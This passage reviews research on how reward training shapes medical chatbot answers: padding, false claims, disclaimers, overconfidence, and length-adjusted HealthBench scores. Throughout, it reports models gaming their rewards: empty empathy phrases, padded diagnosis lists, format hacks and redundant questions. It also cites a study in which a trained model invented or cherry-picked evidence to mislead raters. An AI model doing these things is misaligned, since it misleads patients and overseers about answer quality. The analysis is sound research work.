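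| Model | Claims per answer | False claims per answer | Share of claims that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 15.8 | 4.8 | 30.5% |
| Trained with GPT-4o-mini as grader | 38.4 | 17.3 | 45.1% |
| Trained by self-distillation | 25.8 | 9.1 | 35.1% |

In the run with a grader, the answers gained about 23 claims, and the number of false claims rose by 12.5, more than half of the net increase. Self-distillation did less harm but still almost doubled the number of false claims per answer.

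The student's target is now the answer that the base model would write if given the rubric. That answer can contain any fault the rubric doesn't mention, and it may be strained by fitting in all thirty criteria. The teacher also cannot supply medical knowledge that the base model lacks. Rezaei and colleagues measured rubric scores, length and false claims but did not have judges compare the answers without a rubric, which is the test that models trained on coverage have failed.

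## Disclaimers and confident tone: what has been measured

Most training experiments measured length, coverage and errors, which are fairly easy to count, but few measured stock disclaimers or confident tone. Training may make answers more or less cautious, depending on how they are scored. A rubric can give points for a warning even when the case doesn't call for one, which would make answers more cautious. But people tend to mark down answers that sound unsure, so training on their ratings would have the opposite effect.

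### Warnings that earn points

A stock disclaimer, such as "This information is not a substitute for professional medical advice," fits any message. A useful safety instruction is specific to the case, such as "If your baby is under three months old and has a temperature of 38 °C or more, see a doctor today." A parent can act on this instruction because it gives a threshold and a deadline. "Please consult your doctor" can be either, depending on the case.

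Mahmoud and colleagues found that criteria asking for such warnings made up 8.4% of the weight in their medical rubrics. A typical criterion requires the answer to advise consulting a healthcare provider before acting. In the run with the strong grader, the model went from meeting 25.6% of these criteria to meeting 60.4%, the largest rise of any category. Given the weights, this category accounted for more than a fifth of the total gain in rubric score.

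HealthBench gives warnings even more weight, 18.6%, so physicians evidently value them too. On HealthBench questions, the same model met 45.4% of the warning criteria before training and 56.2% afterwards, about the same rise as for criteria that require a list.

The rubric-free judges had instructions to reward appropriate caveats, yet their safety ratings barely changed. The new warnings may have been mostly stock phrases, or useful warnings may have made up for new errors. Mahmoud and colleagues did not sort the warnings by kind, so their results fit both explanations.

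### Fewer disclaimers, but plenty of referrals

Newer language models give fewer medical disclaimers than older ones, which suggests that current training isn't inflating disclaimers in commercial chatbots. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) reports disclaimer rates for 17 models, each asked 500 common health questions three times. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2022, gave a disclaimer in 26.3% of its answers. The average was 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for those from 2024 and 0.97% for those from 2025.

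These averages make the decline look more regular than it is. Most of the 2024 average came from one model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, which gave a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers. Sharma and colleagues also report a fall to 1.05% for questions about medical images, but this does not match their other figures. Gemini 2.0 Flash alone had rates of 26% to 69% across the different kinds of image, which would put the average for the four 2025 models at about 10%.

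A bigger limitation is that only statements of the model's own limits, such as "I am an AI", counted as disclaimers. Advice to consult a physician did not count, although many rubric criteria reward it.

Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, counted both referrals and disclaimers. In July 2025, they sent 227 real patient questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About 97% of the 908 answers advised seeing a professional, and fewer than 1% had neither a referral nor a disclaimer. Grok 3, which was in both studies, gave no disclaimers by the narrower definition, but 89% of its answers to these patients told them outright to see a professional, some urgently.

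All four models used more urgent wording in their referrals when a doctor and a psychologist had rated the patient's question as more urgent. But the instruction to see a professional was close to a stock phrase for GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 3, which still gave it plainly in response to most low-urgency questions, where self-care or a later check would do.

The models also differed in how often they referred patients urgently. GPT-4o gave an urgent referral in 23 answers and Claude Sonnet 4 in 87, although the raters put only 40 questions in the highest category. The referral counts are approximate because GPT-4o classified the answers, and its agreement with doctors was only moderate for some models.

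Other counts vary so much that a single trend is hard to support. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* tested newer models, such as ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on low back pain and found disclaimers in 82.8% of answers to text questions and 28% of answers about images. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* reports that GPT-4o gave a disclaimer in 96.9% of its answers about children's hip X-rays. Sharma and colleagues defined disclaimers similarly but found almost none in answers about images from the late-2024 versions of GPT-4o.

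The wording of the request may explain some of this. In *Assessing large language models as assistive tools in medical consultations*, which tested questions about Kawasaki disease, from 1.3% to around 70% of GPT-4o's answers included a disclaimer or a referral, depending on the type of prompt. That range is wider than the decline from 2022 to 2025.

So the statement "I am not a doctor" has probably become rarer in some settings, while advice to see a doctor is still very common. The decline is evidence against the general claim that training fills answers with disclaimers, but it doesn't contradict the result from Mahmoud and colleagues, because their criteria mostly concern referrals. None of these counts compares a model before and after a particular stage of training, and Sharma and colleagues say they cannot tell which design changes caused the decline.

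### Whether a disclaimer helps the reader

A disclaimer could still be useful if it appeared mainly on risky answers. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* tested this with ten invented cases. For DeepSeek R1, the share of answers with a disclaimer was almost unrelated to the share that were potentially harmful, so the disclaimer would not have helped a patient tell which answers to distrust. Ten cases are too few to rule out a modest relation.

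A disclaimer might also prompt people to seek help, whatever the quality of the answer. Reis and colleagues report that participants in *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* were more likely to contact a health professional if they heard a disclaimer. Reis and colleagues also cite work suggesting that disclaimers alone have little effect on what users think or do. A rubric criterion that gives points for any disclaimer may therefore reward a sentence that has little benefit.

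### Assertive answers hide errors

The best evidence on confident tone comes from older models doing general tasks, so it concerns how the problem could arise rather than how today's medical chatbots sound. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told language models to respond either cautiously or authoritatively to requests such as summarising a news article or explaining how to do something. Crowdworkers then looked for errors, and the researchers checked a sample themselves.

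The crowdworkers missed some factual errors in all kinds of answers, but they missed more in the assertive ones. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in answers written without any instruction about tone, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious answers.

A separate group rated how assertive each answer sounded, and these ratings correlated at 0.68 with ratings of overall quality. Hosking and colleagues note that the causation could run either way, since good answers may simply sound more assertive. Besides changing the tone, the instructions to be cautious tended to make answers shorter, and 24% of the cautious answers were refusals, compared with 3.5% normally. The researchers excluded refusals when they compared error rates, so refusals do not explain the missed errors.

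A reward model fitted to such ratings would learn the bias. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences, sounded more assertive than other models at the same level of quality. But the models came from different companies and differed in many other ways, and the researchers call this evidence preliminary.

### Reward models penalise hedging

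*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) suggests that the preference is more against expressions of doubt than for expressions of certainty. The researchers gave an open reward model questions about capital cities, each with the opening words of a reply, and compared its scores for different wordings. In a separate experiment, they showed people similar openings and asked them whether they would rely on the answer or look it up.

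| Wording | Example | Average reward | How often people relied on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | "The answer is" | 4.03 | Nearly 90% |
| Emphatic | "I'm certain it's" | 0.82 | Nearly 90% |
| Hedged | "I think it's" | −1.86 | About 10% |

The human comparisons used to train this reward model showed the same tendency more weakly. Hedged wording appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of preferred ones. Emphatic wording was also slightly more common in the rejected texts.

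A model trained on such a reward could sound confident to readers just by dropping words like "may" and "probably". A test that checks only for phrases such as "I'm certain" would miss this. However, the reward scores are for unfinished sentences about capitals, so they are a poor guide to how much a hedge would lower the score of a full medical answer. A hedge may also deserve a lower score when the fact is well established.

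Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, ran a cleaner test by holding the answer fixed. They used reward models to score two copies of the same answer, each with a random confidence score on a scale of 0 to 10. One copy's confidence score was between 7 and 10, and the other's was between 0 and 3. The reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, even for answers that human raters had rejected. This test was also not specific to medicine, and a number after an answer is an unusual way to express confidence to a patient.

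### When the rater cannot check the answer

Training on human approval could teach a model to argue convincingly for wrong answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported this effect in tests of reading comprehension and programming. In the reading task, a small model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. People then had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the story in front of them.

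After the model was trained against a reward model based on general human preferences, the evaluators accepted its answers 9.4 percentage points more often, but its accuracy barely changed. On questions it got wrong both before and after training, the evaluators accepted 46.7% of its answers before and 70.2% after. Participants said that the trained model invented evidence or cherry-picked it from the story.

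*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) identifies serious faults in that paper's set-up. The reward model never received the story, so it could not assess whether an answer was right. During training, the language model received only the first few hundred words of the story, which in 86% to 88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. As a result, the language model could improve almost nothing except its persuasiveness.

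Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared when Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. They re-ran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation. Even when they shortened the stories again, accuracy did not fall as the reward rose, so the original result also depended on the older model or on other details.

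The original experiment is therefore weak evidence about ordinary training, but its faults resemble a real problem in medicine. A patient who rates a reply about a rare disease may have no way to check it, and a small model may not know the right answer. If training uses many such ratings, the model can learn little from them except what sounds right. No one appears to have tested whether ratings from physicians with time to consult references would prevent this in medical models.

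### Lay trust in medical answers

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) asked people to rate medical answers without knowing who wrote them. Low-accuracy chatbot answers scored slightly higher than doctors' answers on every measure, including trust, though the differences were not statistically significant. Participants were also as willing to act on the inaccurate answers as on a doctor's. This is further evidence that lay ratings can miss medical errors, but the study did not vary tone, so confident wording may not have been the reason.

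Readers can also trust an answer that sounds cautious. In the experiment by Ruben and colleagues, readers trusted ChatGPT's answers about 0.8 points more than physicians' on a five-point scale, regardless of which author the researchers named. Coders rated ChatGPT's answers as less directive than the physicians' and as encouraging follow-up much more (2.71 against 1.61 on a scale from 1 to 3).

One of the questions came from a 28-year-old frightened by a possible narrowing of the aorta. The physician promised that the condition would not make the patient "drop dead suddenly". ChatGPT replied that it was difficult to judge how likely the condition was and recommended a thorough evaluation by a cardiologist. The answers also differed in warmth and organisation, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of caution, but it suggests that a reward based on patients' trust would not always favour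 the most assertive answer.

### Rewards for honest confidence

*Calibration* is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model states 80% confidence, it is right about 80% of the time. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) notes that a reward for correctness alone does not depend on the confidence the model states. The model therefore loses no reward by always claiming to be certain. The same is true of a medical rubric that only checks facts, if the grader gives "the dose is probably 5 ml" and "the dose is 5 ml" the same credit.

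A reward can also make honesty the best policy. One example in the paper gives a model with probability $p$ of being right, which states a confidence of $c$, an expected reward of

$$E(c,p)=\frac{(pk+1)\ln(ck+1)-ck}{(k+1)\ln(k+1)-k}$$

where $k$ is a positive constant. Setting the derivative with respect to $c$ to zero gives $c=p$, so the model earns the most by stating its true chance of being right. With $k=1$ and a 60% chance, it earns 0.39 for stating 60%, 0.33 for stating 90% and 0.31 for stating 30%. Overstating by 30 points costs less than understating by 30, which is why the paper describes this reward as biased towards overconfidence.

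Training on human preferences does not always make calibration worse. Leng and colleagues say that it did in their experiments, but their results are mixed. Calibration error fell in nine of twelve tests for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, but rose in most tests for a Mistral model. Calibration error can also fall because accuracy rises, even if the model's stated confidence stays just as high. On one set of mathematics problems, the Llama model's accuracy rose from 55% to 74% and its calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.26, which implies that its average stated confidence was close to 100% both before and after training.

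They also tested a correction that adjusts the reward during training:

$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r-\bar r)(s-0.5)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the reward for the answer without its confidence score, $\bar r$ is a running average of recent rewards, and $s$ is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. If the model states 90% confidence, an answer one point better than average gains 0.8 and an answer one point worse loses 0.8. On a test of common-sense questions, the Llama model's calibration error was 0.17 after ordinary training and 0.05 with the correction, with almost the same accuracy. The improvement was smaller on several other tests. In medicine, the correction would still depend on the reward model to recognise a good answer. If the reward model overrated a wrong dose, training would encourage the language model to state that dose confidently.

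### The missing experiment in medicine

Mahmoud et al., Liu et al., and Ryu et al. all compared medical answers before and after training, but they do not appear to have measured how sure the answers sounded. Without that measurement, we cannot tell whether rubric or preference training makes medical models overconfident.

Much of the material for such a study already exists, because Mahmoud and colleagues checked the factual claims in answers from different stages of training. Someone could label each claim as hedged, plain or emphatic. The most useful figure would be the share of wrong claims that are hedged. If that share fell from 30% to 10% while accuracy stayed the same, patients would get less warning about the same rate of errors. If hedges disappeared only from correct claims, the answers would have improved.

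Researchers could use the same answers to study disclaimers. A model learning to judge urgency should add referrals mainly where patients need them. If it adds them just as quickly to replies about minor injuries, such as paper cuts, that would suggest it is learning a stock phrase.

The study should also train one copy of the model on a rubric and another on human preferences, because the two rewards may change the model in different ways. Before training, the researchers could reword existing answers, changing only "may be" to "is", and have both reward systems score the two versions. If the more confident version scored higher even when the claim was false, they would know to watch for unwarranted confidence during training.

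## What developers of medical models report from their own training

Some teams that build medical models describe what went wrong during training. Their accounts cover products that people use and rewards that the controlled experiments left out, such as scores for a whole consultation. These accounts are weaker evidence than the experiments, because a team usually mentions a fault to introduce its remedy and rarely counts how often the fault occurred.

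### Sympathy that earns points

*Doctor-R1* describes an 8-billion-parameter model that learned by interviewing simulated patients. A grader scored each turn from −5 to +5 on eight qualities, including safety, accuracy, information gathering and empathy. Early in training, the model began repeating empathetic statements that contained little information, which raised its empathy score. The developers noticed because they read about 50 high-scoring dialogues a day. They do not report how many of those dialogues had the problem.

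In response, they adjusted the weights and the safety veto. With the final weights, going from neutral to perfect empathy adds 0.08 to a reward that runs from −1 to 1, the same as 2.5 points of accuracy. The veto sets the reward to −1 if the safety score is negative, so kind words cannot make up for dangerous advice. It sets the reward to −0.75 if the reasoning or accuracy score is negative. But a kind, empty reply avoids the veto unless the grader scores its reasoning below neutral. The developers write that later reviews confirmed the fix, but they give no figures.

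The developers measured fewer safety violations with the veto than without it, but the difference may be due to chance. If the published rates are shares of the 500 test conversations, there were four violations with the veto and nine without it. A split at least that uneven would occur about a quarter of the time even if the veto had no effect. The developers also counted violations with their own evaluator, so any danger it missed during training could also go uncounted in the test.

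In one published example, a simulated patient with a cough turns out to have coughed up half a litre of blood. A model from the Chinese company Baichuan learns the amount and immediately tells the patient to call emergency services. Doctor-R1 asks two more questions after learning the amount, then sends the patient to hospital with the words "I am here to support you". Doctor-R1 scored 0.90 and the Baichuan model 0.40, partly because the Baichuan model skipped some questions and used no empathetic wording. Many physicians would probably prefer the quicker reply.

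Training still seems to have helped Doctor-R1. On MAQuE, a benchmark of simulated consultations, its accuracy rose from 49% to 60%, while its empathy score rose from 43 to 94. Two physicians who scored 40 cases gave Doctor-R1 4.30 out of 5 and Baichuan's much larger model 4.31. But their rankings correlated with the training grader's at only about 0.24, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The physician evaluation left out the base model, so we don't know how physicians would have rated the change.

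### Diagnoses that match almost anything

A diagnosis seems easier to score than a conversation, because the case report contains the right answer. In *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 959 pathology cases. The model reads the patient's history and a description of the tissue, lists up to ten possible diagnoses and requests tests. After receiving the results, it gives a final diagnosis. A larger language model checks whether the correct diagnosis is on the list.

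The model raised its score in two ways. It added rare diseases to its list of diagnoses for every case, including some that the patient's sex ruled out. It also gave diagnoses so broad that the checking model accepted them as matches for many diseases. Both are forms of criterion stuffing, with the list of diagnoses in place of the checklist.

To discourage long lists, the researchers made the reward depend on the position $i$ of the correct diagnosis in a list of $n$:

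$$R_d = \frac{e^{-i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-j/\tau}}$$

A list without the correct diagnosis earns no reward. The constant $\tau$ determines how much the reward depends on the position of the correct diagnosis and the length of the list. At $\tau = 0.8$, a correct first diagnosis earns 1 if it is the only one listed and 0.71 in a list of five. Adding five more diseases lowers the reward by only another 0.001, so the formula does almost nothing to discourage padding a list that is already long. At $\tau = 1.5$, the same padding lowers the reward by 0.017.

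The researchers compared several versions of the reward:

| Reward | Average length of first list | Correct diagnosis on first list | Correct final diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if the list contains the diagnosis, otherwise 0 | 9.56 | 62.4% | 31.4% |
| $\tau = 0.8$ throughout | 8.66 | 65.2% | 32.5% |
| $\tau = 1.5$ throughout | 7.25 | 57.2% | 31.6% |
| $\tau = 0.8$ before test results, 1.5 after | 7.39 | 64.8% | 38.2% |

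The last version shortened the lists by about two diseases without making them less accurate, and it improved the final diagnosis. This is one of the few countermeasures for which developers report a measured effect.

Hua and colleagues also subtract 0.3 from the reward when a diagnosis contradicts the facts or is too vague. The checking model compares each suggested diagnosis with similar but wrong diagnoses from the original case report, and treats it as too vague if it fits most of them. Only 384 of the 959 training cases came with a list of these wrong diagnoses, and the researchers did not test the penalty separately.

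Their own examples suggest that it did not fix the problem. For a woman with Kaposi sarcoma, a cancer of the blood vessel lining, eight of the trained model's ten suggestions began with "metastatic". One was metastatic lipoma, although a lipoma is a benign growth. The correct diagnosis was not on the list. The model then requested PCR and FISH, two general laboratory techniques, without specifying what to test for. The results were positive for HHV-8, the virus that causes Kaposi sarcoma, and the model made the right diagnosis. The simulated laboratory has access to the true diagnosis when it generates results, so a vague request can return the decisive clue.

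Across all test cases, the trained model ranked first of nine for including the correct diagnosis in its list but only sixth for the final diagnosis. This could be because it had learned to list a wide range of diagnoses, or because it is small and has less medical knowledge than the larger models. Most of the others had at least 32 billion parameters.

### Exam questions and the format of the answer

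Models can exploit a reward even when it is based on an answer key. Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, trained two models with 3 billion parameters on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. The instructions required the model to reason in one marked section and answer in another. Some responses gave the answer in the reasoning section without any reasoning. Others put the reasoning before the reasoning section.

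The researchers added a penalty for each fault. One applies when the reasoning section resembles phrases such as "the correct answer is", and the other when too many words come before the section. They then measured how often answers broke the format, on the same exam and on health questions from another source:

| Model and questions | Untrained | Trained without penalties | Trained with penalties |
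|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, same exam | 3% | 11% | 6% |
| Llama, other source | 30% | 32% | 36% |
| Qwen, same exam | 60% | 23% | 5% |
| Qwen, other source | 57% | 45% | 20% |

Only the first row looks like a case of reward hacking that a penalty reduced. The untrained Qwen model broke the format in 60% of its answers, before it had any reward to exploit, so much of what the measure counts is ordinary failure to follow instructions. For Llama, the penalties did not help on questions from the other source.

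In a separate test, the penalties cut violations from 13% of answers to 2%. Almost all of the violations were misplaced reasoning. Even without the penalties, at most 1% of answers lacked reasoning, which is the more worrying fault. The test detects faults by the same rules as the penalties, so a model that avoided the listed phrases could skip its reasoning and still pass. Fifteen people preferred the trained Llama model's responses to the untrained model's, but they did not compare models trained with and without the penalties.

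### Baichuan's move from fixed to changing rubrics

Baichuan's M2 was the model that responded quickly to the bleeding patient. *Baichuan-M2* (2025) describes how the company trained this 32-billion-parameter model partly on rubrics that another language model wrote for each case. To prepare the rubric writer's training data, clinical experts chose criteria from machine-written lists and gave each a weight from −10 to 10. On 100 cases, the finished rubric writer agreed with experts 92.7% of the time, by a lenient measure that counted two criteria as agreeing if they assessed the same general quality. The team credited its scoring system for M2 scoring above 32 on HealthBench Hard, which only GPT-5 had done before.

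Five months later, in *Baichuan-M3* (2026), the company called the same rubric method "highly susceptible" to reward hacking. The team reported wordiness, defensive stock phrases and invented details, but gave no counts. The admission is still fairly credible because it concerns a model the company had already released and promoted. Mahmoud and colleagues also measured wordiness and false details under controlled conditions. The "defensive" phrases were probably stock disclaimers, which few other training reports mention.

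The team blames rubrics that depended only on the question, since a model can learn to predict what such a rubric will reward. M3's rubrics have a fixed core and a changing part. A language model drafts new criteria for the changing part by looking for hidden defects in high-scoring answers, and human experts review the drafts. A criterion is added only if many answers violate it, and removed once the model meets it consistently. Removing old criteria keeps them from diluting the reward, but a defect could return once no criterion penalises it.

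M3 scored 44.4 on HealthBench Hard, well above M2. The improvement cannot be credited to the changing rubrics alone, because the team also reorganised the training and added a reward for factual accuracy.

### A reward against false claims

As M2 came to satisfy the common criteria, it added rarer clinical details that could earn the remaining points, and these made false statements more likely. For M3, the team therefore built a system that splits each answer into separate factual claims and searches medical sources for evidence on each one. A claim counts against the answer if the sources refute it or leave it uncertain.

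Searching for every claim would have been too slow, so the system reuses earlier verdicts on similar claims. This cut searches by about 85%. The team acknowledges that the system may treat two claims with slightly different doses as the same. That is a serious weakness in medicine, although the team says a later step that filters the verdicts deals with it.

The simplest penalty would be the share of claims that are wrong, but the team points out that a model can lower this share without correcting anything. If two of an answer's ten claims are false, adding ten obvious truths cuts its error rate from 20% to 10%. A model can also avoid the penalty by saying very little.

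M3's reward groups claims that mean the same thing, so repeating one truth in ten ways no longer helps. It also weights each claim by its similarity to the closest sentence in the answer, which the team intends to penalize errors in the main diagnosis more than errors in marginal remarks. But similarity to a sentence is a poor measure of medical importance. "Drinking water is good for you" gets nearly full weight if it stands as its own sentence, so ten different obvious truths would still dilute the penalty for an error. A wrong dose inside a long sentence may get less weight.

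To keep the model from becoming too cautious, the penalty grows with the rubric score $R_{\text{task}}$:

$$R = R_{\text{task}} - \lambda f, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{1+e^{-50(R_{\text{task}}-0.85)}}$$

Here $f$ is the weighted share of claims that are wrong or uncertain. If that share is 20%, the formula gives:

| Rubric score | Strength of penalty $\lambda$ | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
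| 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.78 |
| 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.75 |

False claims barely reduce the reward when the rubric score is below 0.75. Models tend to get low rubric scores on hard questions, where they probably also make more mistakes, so the penalty may be missing where patients need it most. The formula also gives an answer that scores 0.80 on the rubric a higher reward than one that scores 0.95 if 20% of the claims in each are wrong. Whenever more than 8% of claims are wrong, meeting more criteria lowers the reward over some range of rubric scores.

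The team reports that in comparison runs, models learned medical reasoning first and factual accuracy later, as intended. A model can also avoid the odd effect by correcting its errors, which raises the reward whatever the rubric score.

### Padding a consultation with questions

The Baichuan team warns that a model rewarded only for the whole consultation can pad it with redundant questions to collect more of the expected information. Ordinary GRPO makes this worse because it gives every question in a successful consultation the same credit.

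M3's training checks each exchange separately. If a question repeats an earlier one, the algorithm multiplies the consultation's reward by a small factor, such as 0.1, before calculating that exchange's advantage. Suppose a consultation earns 0.7 in a group whose rewards average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Its useful questions have an advantage of +1, while a repeated question has (0.07 − 0.6)/0.1, or −5.3. Training then makes the useful questions more likely and the repeated one much less likely.

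The company tested M3 on ScanBench, its own benchmark of 303 cases. To score the interview, GPT-4.1 checks how many of about 29 items per case the model asked about. M3 scored 74.9, more than 20 points above experienced hospital physicians. This comparison favours thorough questioning, since the benchmark's creators classify nearly half of the items as supplementary. A physician who skips them loses points even if the answers would not have changed the diagnosis. But M3 also ranked first for choosing tests and for the final diagnosis, so some of its extra questions may have been useful.

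### Who checks the result

Developers often report gains on a benchmark that resembles their reward. InfiMed-ORBIT and ConRub-Med were both trained with rubrics and made large gains on HealthBench Hard, which also grades with rubrics. NAVER's report on KMed-31B is more informative than most because it includes length-adjusted scores.

The result can also depend on who runs the test. Baichuan reported a score of more than 32 for M2 on HealthBench Hard, while *Doctor-R1* reported 23.7 for the same model. *Doctor-R1* used only 300 English-language cases and its own settings, which may account for the difference. Each team had a reason to want its own model to look good. The gap of more than eight points is larger than many of the improvements that developers report.

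Developers are probably less likely to publish failures they could not fix. A researcher has little to gain from a paper about a training run that went wrong for unknown reasons, and a company may not want to discuss faults in a model it is selling. The published accounts are therefore good evidence that models can learn these habits, but not of how common the habits are.

Independent clinical checks are rare. In a heart-disease study from June 2026, an independent clinician judged 61% of a rubric-trained model's answers clinically acceptable and fewer than 2% unsafe. If no unsafe answer counted as acceptable, at least 37% were inadequate but not unsafe. This is encouraging evidence that rubric training can produce a model that gives few dangerous answers. Measuring how much the training contributed would require the same clinician to judge the base model's answers too, without knowing which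 model wrote each answer.

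## Deployed chatbots: answer length, published scores and physician comparisons

Unlike the small models in the training experiments, ChatGPT gives medical advice to millions of people. OpenAI acknowledges that its health benchmarks share a weakness with the rewards in those experiments. When it released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it wrote that long answers can raise scores on tests like HealthBench "without underlying improvements in usability and safety in real-world use", so it began publishing scores corrected for length.

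### How the correction works

OpenAI adjusts HealthBench scores for length, leaving the score of a 2,000-character answer (a little over 300 words) unchanged. For every 500 characters beyond that, it deducts 2.99 points on HealthBench, 3.92 on HealthBench Hard and 0.20 on HealthBench Consensus, all on a scale of 0 to 100. It deducts 1.47 points on HealthBench Professional, a newer set of 525 conversations between clinicians and a chatbot. Shorter answers gain points at the same rates.

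GPT-5.1's answers on HealthBench averaged 4,222 characters and scored 64.2. They exceed the reference length by 2,222 characters, so the deduction is 2,222/500 × 2.99, or 13.3 points, which leaves 50.9. Of the five models in the April comparison, GPT-5.1 has the highest score before the adjustment and the lowest after it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) give figures for newer models:

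| Model | Average length on HealthBench (characters) | Unadjusted score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,760 | 56.9 | 58.3 |

OpenAI set the deductions by running several of its own models at different verbosity settings and measuring how the score changed with length. Each deduction therefore equals the typical gain from writing more, whether the extra text is padding or useful information. The adjusted score estimates how a model would have done at 2,000 characters, but it doesn't measure whether GPT-5.1's extra 2,222 characters helped anyone.

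GPT-5.1's rank also depends on the size of the deduction. Anything above 0.42 points per 500 characters would put it behind GPT-5, so its lead almost certainly came from length. The claim that it was the worst of the five is much less secure, because the deduction would have to exceed 2.2 points to put it last, and at half of OpenAI's rate it would come third.

### Why HealthBench Consensus barely changes with length

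The deduction on HealthBench Consensus is only a fifteenth of the one on HealthBench. Perhaps its criteria give long answers no advantage. But OpenAI's models already score about 95 on it, so extra text has few points left to gain. It is more informative to compare each deduction with the points that a model still misses, here using GPT-5.5's unadjusted scores:

| Benchmark | Points missed | Deduction per 500 characters | Deduction as a share of points missed |
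|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 41.6 | 2.99 | 7.2% |
| HealthBench Hard | 66.2 | 3.92 | 5.9% |
| HealthBench Consensus | 4.3 | 0.20 | 4.7% |
| HealthBench Professional | 42.8 | 1.47 | 3.4% |

By this rough measure, Consensus is about as sensitive to length as the other benchmarks, and its deduction is small mostly because the models score close to the maximum.

Consensus scores can still fall when long answers go wrong. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, a small model's score on the same criteria fell by more than half as its answers grew longer. GPT-5.1 scored 95.8 with answers of about 4,200 characters, and GPT-6 Astra scored 95.4 with answers less than half as long. So unless the grader missed the problem, GPT-5.1 apparently still did the critical things, such as sending emergency patients to hospital, despite its wordiness.

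### Newer models write less

The average HealthBench answer shrank from 4,222 characters for GPT-5.1 to 1,760 for GPT-6 Astra. Much of that drop came before OpenAI published its first adjusted scores, since GPT-5.4's answers already averaged 2,275 characters.

The best evidence of real improvement comes from HealthBench Professional. GPT-5.1 scored 48.0 there before adjustment, with answers of 4,863 characters, and GPT-6 Astra scored 68.2 with answers of 3,185. Padding cannot explain the higher score, because the answers were shorter. The models could still have faults that the rubrics don't cover.

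The models that most people use show a similar pattern. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), published in August, covers the models that replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT. On HealthBench, the new version of GPT-5.6 Sol scored 52.1 before adjustment with answers of 1,514 characters, compared with 50.9 and 1,922 characters for GPT-5.5 Instant. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna scored 50.7 with 1,567 characters, almost the same score as GPT-5.5 Instant with shorter answers.

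On HealthBench, the adjusted score rose by only 0.6 points from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. From GPT-5.5 to the July version of GPT-5.6 Sol, the unadjusted score fell by 2.8 points and the adjusted score rose by half a point, which OpenAI describes as flat. OpenAI believes its best models are approaching a "noise ceiling" on HealthBench, a level above which differences mean little. If so, the ceiling applies only to answers of a given length, because GPT-5.1 scored 64.2 simply by writing more.

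### Other companies' models

The correction also changes the ranking of models from different companies. In NAVER's own tests, its medical model KMed-31B led GPT-5.6 Sol on HealthBench Hard by 41.9 to 38.6 before correction. KMed-31B's answers were about 4,100 characters long, against 1,700 for Sol. After correction, KMed-31B trailed by 25.3 to 41.2. A deduction of 0.7 points per 500 characters would have put Sol ahead.

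In the same tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 led Sol on HealthBench Professional by 67.9 to 62.4 before adjustment for length and trailed by 57.8 to 59.1 after it. This reversal is less secure, because it holds only if the deduction is at least 1.2 points per 500 characters, which is close to OpenAI's 1.47. OpenAI estimated the 1.47 figure from its own models, so the formula penalises another company's models if their extra text contains more useful information than OpenAI's does.

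A length-adjusted score is hard to interpret when it is published alone. The software company Vellum lists adjusted HealthBench Professional scores of 60.9 for Claude Fable 5 and 56.6 for the later Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 may give worse advice, or it may give the same advice in about 1,500 more characters. Readers need the unadjusted score and the answer length to tell which is true, and OpenAI's system cards include both.

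Longer answers can score higher, although length does not always decide the ranking. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested ten systems on 1,217 open-ended clinical tasks in Chinese. When they asked two of the models for concise, normal or detailed answers, the score rose by 5.8 points per 1,000 characters. OpenAI reports a similar figure of 6.0 for HealthBench, but the two are hard to compare because a Chinese character carries more meaning than an English letter.

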